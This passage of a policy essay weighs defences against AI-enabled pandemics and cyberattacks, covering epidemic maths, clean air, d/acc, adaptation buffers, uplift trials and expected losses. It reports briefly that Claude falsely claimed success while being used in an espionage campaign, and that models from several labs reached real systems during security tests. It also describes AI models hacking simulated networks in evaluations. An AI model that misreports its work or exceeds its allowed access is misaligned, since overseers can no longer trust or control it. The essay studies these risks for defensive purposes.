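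Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work. Defenders can't remove everyone's susceptibility to disease the way they can find and fix software flaws. However, an epidemic lasts only while the pathogen keeps infecting new people, which is a weakness that a cyberattack lacks.

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks once this number is below 1. If it starts at 3, defenders need to prevent just over two-thirds of transmission. Three measures that each prevent 35%, acting independently, would lower it to 3 × 0.65³, or 0.82. Measures this weak can therefore end an epidemic together, whereas a guard who stopped 35% of thieves would be useless at a warhead store. For a disease as contagious as measles, with a starting value of 12, the same three measures would leave the reproduction number at 3.3, and the epidemic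 would keep growing.

These measures don't require finding the attacker or controlling a supplier, and they also work against natural outbreaks. They limit an attack but don't prevent the first infections.

Health authorities can detect an outbreak early by looking for traces of a pathogen in wastewater, testing patients or searching public reports for unusual illness. During the Covid pandemic, cities that sampled wastewater often saw signs of rising infections several days before confirmed cases rose. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with. But a test for one virus won't find a different one, so to detect an unfamiliar pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence the genetic material in a sample more broadly. Even this may not reveal a new disease until many people have it. The sampling sites and laboratories also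 have to be in place before the outbreak.

**Protective equipment.** A well-fitting respirator filters the air whatever pathogen is in it. If a mask halves the amount of pathogen its wearer breathes out and the amount they breathe in, exposure falls to a quarter when both people wear one. Stockpiles can reach essential workers in days or weeks if officials have planned the distribution. Without stockpiles, hospitals compete for whatever factories can make, as they did for months in 2020. Ten million workers using one disposable respirator a day would need 1.8 billion in six months. They would need only ten million reusable ones, plus replacement filters, so reusable respirators are much easier to stockpile.

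Ventilation, filters and germicidal light all lower the amount of live pathogen in indoor air. Far-UVC is germicidal ultraviolet light at a wavelength that seems much safer for skin and eyes than the usual one. In one of the most promising tests, it cleaned the air as effectively as 184 air changes an hour, while American health officials recommend at least five. In a well-mixed room that already has three air changes an hour, adding the equivalent of 184 would cut the steady concentration of live pathogen by 98%, to 3/187 of its former level.

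The number of infections would probably fall by less, because people also infect each other at close range, before a lamp or filter has time to act, and in places without one. Researchers still lack good data on how effective and safe far-UVC is in ordinary buildings over long periods. Filters are better understood, but they can be noisy and work less well in large rooms. Advocates of lamps and advocates of filters disagree about which is cheaper, and the answer depends on the room and on the price of lamps, which has ranged from about $500 to $2,500.

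Once installed, any of these devices works from the first day of an outbreak without anyone in the room having to decide to use it. Buildings, like computers, have many owners, but they can't be updated over a network, so equipping most shared indoor spaces in a country would probably take years.

**Vaccines and treatments.** Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020. About 11 months later, British regulators authorised a vaccine that had completed a large trial. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as quickly. By the end of 2021, roughly half of the world's people had completed a first course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. At about 40 million doses a day, close to the fastest pace of 2021, giving everybody one dose would take almost seven months. Effective antiviral pills took nearly two years to develop.

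| Defence | Work needed beforehand | Time before it helps in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Sampling sites, laboratories | Days to weeks |
| Stockpiled respirators | Stock and a distribution plan | Days to weeks |
| Respirators without a stockpile | None | Months |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years of installation | None |
| New vaccine, at Covid's pace | Research on related viruses, factories | 11 months, then about another year to reach half the world |

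The times are rough, but they show that vaccines alone can't provide enough protection. Infections that double every three days grow about a thousandfold in a month. If masks and clean air stretch the doubling time to 12 days, infections grow less than sixfold. Slower spread also makes a late vaccine more useful, because more people are still uninfected when it arrives.

### Defensive accelerationism

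Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a political programme around defences of this kind. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls it d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants society to speed up technologies that make defence easier, without giving more power to a central authority. His list includes air filters, far-UVC light, wastewater monitoring and open-source vaccines. For computers, it includes security chips in phones, browsers that keep web applications away from a user's files, and hardened operating systems.

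Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence that computer security can work. Anyone who breaks into the right wallets could steal hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously, yet most of the money has not been stolen in over a decade. This is a fair test in one respect, since the attackers are numerous and well motivated. But owners of large sums also have an unusually strong reason to be careful, so the record is weaker evidence that a small firm's server can be protected.

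For biology, Buterin's goal is worldwide access to a vaccine or other preventive treatment within a month of the start of a pandemic. It took more than ten times as long just to get the first Covid vaccine authorised, and nobody has shown that the goal can be met.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines several defences working together in a pandemic in 2042. Heavy air filtering has already slowed the disease, and people carry devices that detect it. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when their device warns them and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months.

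The 60% would be enough to stop the spread only if cleaner air had already cut transmission substantially. If they stopped infecting others, the reproduction number would fall to 40% of its earlier value, so filtering would need to have brought it below 2.5 beforehand. If they only halved the number of people they infected, filtering would need to have brought it below about 1.4. Filtering might achieve this in a society that had 17 years to refit its buildings.

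Most critics of d/acc who worry about AI doubt that there will be 17 years. Buterin says this was the most compelling objection to his first essay. His first proposal in response is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This could push firms that lag on security to patch before an attack rather than after, though a firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear a larger bill.

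If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. One way to do this might be to have industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. So even a programme built around decentralised defence includes a chokepoint as a fallback. The mechanism would have to be built into the chips before the emergency, and Ansari estimated that a simpler one, on-chip metering, would take five and a half to eight years.

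Decentralisation also has a drawback in cybersecurity that Buterin doesn't fully address in his essays. Automatic updates from a large provider are among the best protections a small organisation can get, and they work because one company can change millions of machines. Open-source code and independent checks can reduce how much users have to trust that company, but someone still has to send the updates.

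Money may be a more immediate obstacle. Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, which funds open-source projects, argues in *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026) that the d/acc movement needs funding and a way to identify which technologies actually reduce harm. Clean air is hard to fund, for example, because a school that buys filters pays the full price, while much of the benefit goes to people its pupils would otherwise have infected.

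### Using the time before a capability spreads

In her case for adaptation buffers, Helen Toner argues that it is harder for a government to keep terrorists from using a particular AI ability than to watch the most advanced models. It can track those models by following the largest clusters of chips, but any given ability gets cheaper every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until officials had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She expects controls on a fixed level of ability to become steadily more invasive and less effective in the same way.

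She therefore wants governments to get defenses ready in the months before an ability spreads. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive tools with the best AI models, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. They could also use DNA screening to gain time for these other measures.

In cybersecurity, recent open-weight models have matched closed ones after about four to seven months. Several defences can be set against that lead.

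| Protective step | Time | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to a cloud service, once written | Days or less | Yes |
| Patch at a firm with a two-week policy | Two weeks from release | Yes |
| Equifax's forgotten application | About five months from the warning to discovery of the breach | Only just, if at all |
| Clearing Glasswing's unpatched reports at the pace so far | Nearly four years | No |
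| American DNA screening rules, from the 2025 order to full effect | 29 months | No |
| Covid vaccines, from genome to half the world | About two years | No |

The comparison is loose for the last two rows because the lead may be different in biology. Work on a vaccine for a new disease also can't begin until somebody identifies the disease, so developers are racing against the outbreak rather than the spread of an AI model. But governments can finish the preparation during a buffer, such as factories, trial plans and stockpiles.

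Toner's strategy therefore looks realistic for well-run organisations with central updates, and doubtful for most others. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the changes too hard, and that attacks could then do enormous damage. Someone may also find a way to make models that have already spread much more capable, which would leave almost no warning. She replies that indefinite controls would do worse. The smuggled chips and open-weight models are evidence for this, but the buffer may still be too short.

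She suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the release of open models with new abilities, and researchers can predict dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders could start before the first capable model exists. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because AI companies' own tests gave clear enough warning that such models were coming.

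Some preparations don't depend on predicting the next threat. An accurate list of a company's computers is useful whichever flaw attackers find next, and a filter removes airborne viruses that nobody has sequenced yet. Governments could require both now, for instance by setting air-quality standards that apply whenever an owner builds or refits a school, hospital or office. But a building that is refitted every 20 years might not have to meet those standards until the 2040s.

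## How many attacks must be stopped, and what does one failure cost?

How reliable a defence has to be depends on how many people attack and how much damage each success does. AI could raise the number of capable attackers by making up for skills that people lack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google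 DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, most notably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further into the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

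So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices ten times as capable, but a doubling remains possible.

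Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often made mistakes on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

The participants had some advantages an attacker might lack, because Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But they also faced limits an attacker would not, since they worked four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

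### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more with biology problems that people can solve at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four collections that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so more skilful users would probably have gained more.

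Both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes from the kind of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks so far, but it warns against comparing the sizes of the effects directly, because the studies measured different things.

According to a later analysis described in the review, assessments like Active Site's understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people assume and current models can accurately guide a user through difficult laboratory work. Better instructions would remove one obstacle that the trial's participants faced, but novices would still have to carry them out, and another trial would be needed to show how many could.

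Models have improved a great deal since the trial ended, when OpenAI's newest was GPT-5. The company has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Working by itself, Claude has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. AI systems have also directed robots through routine experiments, in one case with results comparable to manual work. Robots could eventually help novices more than better advice would, because they would replace the manual skill that novices lack. But as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked.

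Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so anyone can now download a model about as capable as those in the trial. The 1.4-fold estimate is best read as the effect of AI that is old and widely available.

### Attacks on simulated and real networks

In cybersecurity, an AI model can carry out the attack itself, so the user's skill matters less. AISI has measured how far models get in simulated company networks, including a 32-step simulation that would take a person around 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this simulation, completing it in three of ten attempts.

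By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Unlike in the earlier simulation, AISI had not planted a way in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but at this price even that rate would be well worth the money to a criminal.

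A real attack would be harder because the test had no safeguards or security staff, a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than this test showed.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular is more cautious about the older of the two models. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones. The model averaged 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's simulation had no monitoring, so it would not have exposed this weakness.

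OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", for the upcoming Astra model. In November it gave both GPT-6.2 models that rating. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating. The disagreement with Irregular may be partly about what counts as "hardened".

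In September 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but Claude sometimes falsely reported success, so people still had to check its results.

Attacks by less sophisticated groups seem to have increased about a year later. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and gave cheap, capable open models as one reason (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked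 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but the timing alone doesn't show that this model was responsible.

None of the weaknesses behind these attacks was new, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also easy to detect, though that may change if attackers try harder to avoid detection. So far, AI seems to have made attacks faster and more numerous without making most of them more sophisticated. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC still responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

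### From capability to attack

People who could carry out an attack almost never want to. Suppose that in any year one capable person in ten million would try to start an epidemic. If 100,000 people had the necessary skills, there would be one attempt every hundred years on average. If AI gave the same skills to ten million people, there would be one a year.

This calculation assumes that people who gain the skills through AI are no more dangerous than the existing experts, but they may well be more dangerous. Learning biology the usual way takes years, during which people build careers and work with colleagues and supervisors who might notice something wrong. AI could give the skills to someone who has none of these.

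Known biological attacks by people outside government have been rare. In 1984, members of a religious group contaminated restaurant food in Oregon and made 751 people ill. In 2001, letters carrying a pathogen killed five Americans. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it turned to a chemical weapon. Aum's failure suggests that successful attacks have been rare partly because some groups that want to carry them out lack the skill, and not only because few groups want to. AI would make the most difference to groups like Aum, which have the intent but not the skill.

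According to the review of AI and biosecurity, uplift is likely to differ between kinds of attacker. Lone attackers gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can combine that help with its members' skills and equipment. Insiders may be able to bypass checks that would stop an outsider. Governments gain relatively less because they can already hire experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could still matter.

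Cyberattacks are constant because they can make money, they are useful for espionage, and many attackers live in countries that won't arrest them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This seems right for cybercrime, where many people already have a motive. It is less reassuring for biology, because even a few people who already want to attack could multiply the number of attempts if AI made them capable.

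Deterrence also works differently in the two fields. A government that releases a contagious pathogen risks infecting its own population, and a group that wants public support would lose it by doing so. Neither consequence would deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Punishment is also a weak threat to an attacker who expects to die or thinks the outbreak will look natural.

Punishment requires investigators to find the culprit. The FBI took more than eight years to close its investigation of the 2001 letters, and the government scientist it held responsible had died before prosecutors could charge him. IFP points out that misused DNA is hard to trace to its manufacturer without good records of orders. In cybersecurity, Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because its service had handled the requests. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers,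 no AI company would have had records of the requests.

Some intrusions now happen without anyone intending them. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems, mostly using basic methods, as Martin reported in September. The threat of arrest cannot deter a model, although legal liability may make its developer more careful.

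### Expected successes and their price

If a defence stops each serious attempt with probability r, the expected number of successes in N attempts is N(1 − r). The table applies this formula to three kinds of attack, assuming a 99% reliable defence. Only the €51, the average face value of a fake euro note, is a measured figure. The others are round numbers for illustration, though IFP does put the cost of Covid in the trillions.

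| | Attempts | Expected successes | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake banknotes | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | €51 | €510,000 |
| Network intrusions | 100,000 | 1,000 | €100,000 | €100 million |
| Pandemic pathogen | 10 | 0.1 | €10 trillion | €1 trillion |

Stopping 99% of attempts is more than enough for banknotes. For networks, the remaining losses would be expensive but bearable if they were spread across many organisations. A 99% success rate is far too low for pathogens, even though it would give the defence about a nine in ten chance of stopping all ten attempts. To reduce the expected loss from pathogens to €100 million, the defence could miss only one attempt in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that it was this reliable would take about three million attempts, all of them stopped.

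A weakness that every attacker would find changes the chance of at least one success, but not the expected number of successes. Suppose a defence has a 1% chance of having such a weakness. Ten attackers would then have 0.1 expected successes, the same as if each had an independent 1% chance, but the chance of at least one success would be 1% instead of almost 10%. For counterfeiting, only the total number of successes matters. In a pandemic, the first success may do most of the damage, so a 1% chance of ten successes could be less bad than ten independent 1% chances of one.

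The loss from an intrusion depends heavily on preparation. A company with working backups can rebuild its computers after a ransomware attack and may lose only a few days' business. But nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and a hospital can't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November that company executives may have to explain empty food shelves, power cuts and bankruptcies. Some malicious programs spread between computers, as WannaCry did, but the owners of infected computers can disconnect them and reinstall the software.

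People infected with a contagious pathogen can pass it on before anyone knows there has been an attack. If each person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each infects only 0.82 others on average, the outbreak dies out after a total of

1 / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 5.6

cases for each initial one. Masks, clean air and the other measures that lower this number therefore also reduce how reliable DNA screening and other controls have to be. In the table's example, if they cut the loss from one release a thousandfold, to €10 billion, a defence that missed one attempt in a thousand would bring the expected loss down to €100 million. A miss rate of one in a thousand is still demanding, but much less so than one in a million. An attack with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people also has a limited cost, since it harms only those it reaches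 directly.

Because the possible loss is so large, a defence that stops only some attacks can still be worth paying for. IFP cites British research estimating that compulsory DNA screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. The exact return is doubtful because it depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. A safeguard can also be worth its cost and still leave a risk that few people would accept if they had a better option.

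### Learning from failures

Cyber defenders suffer enough attacks to learn which defenses work. If a country had 1,000 serious, independent intrusions in a typical year, chance would usually move the total by about 30 either way, so the effect of a new rule that prevented a fifth of them would soon be clear. But if a country suffered one biological attack every ten years on average, it would have to go 30 years without one before it could conclude with 95% confidence that the risk had fallen.

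Defenders can also attack their own networks without doing much harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a British government project that uses AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. It began as a four-week pilot and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The NCSC now plans a £70 million centre to do similar work across the country's critical infrastructure and economy.

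Organisations don't necessarily learn from frequent failures. The NCSC found that even attacks linked to governments often exploited flaws that already had a patch. Horne blames organisations that put off upgrades to save money and says vulnerabilities "have been tolerated for far too long". Small losses may have encouraged these delays, since a firm that recovers cheaply from one intrusion has less reason to spend money preventing the next.

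Biodefence failures could be terrible enough to get everyone's attention, but there have been too few to show which safeguards work. Governments can learn about vaccines, masks and hospitals from natural outbreaks, but not whether DNA screening stops a malicious buyer or whether the fear of arrest deters one.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for experience. In a study that accompanied Active Site's trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. But novices found growing cells much easier than the researchers had expected.

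Trials and test orders to DNA suppliers are probably the best evidence available, since they measure at least some of the steps in an attack without causing harm. But trials are slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later, in February 2026. In cybersecurity, an open-weight model now catches up with a closed one in about that time.
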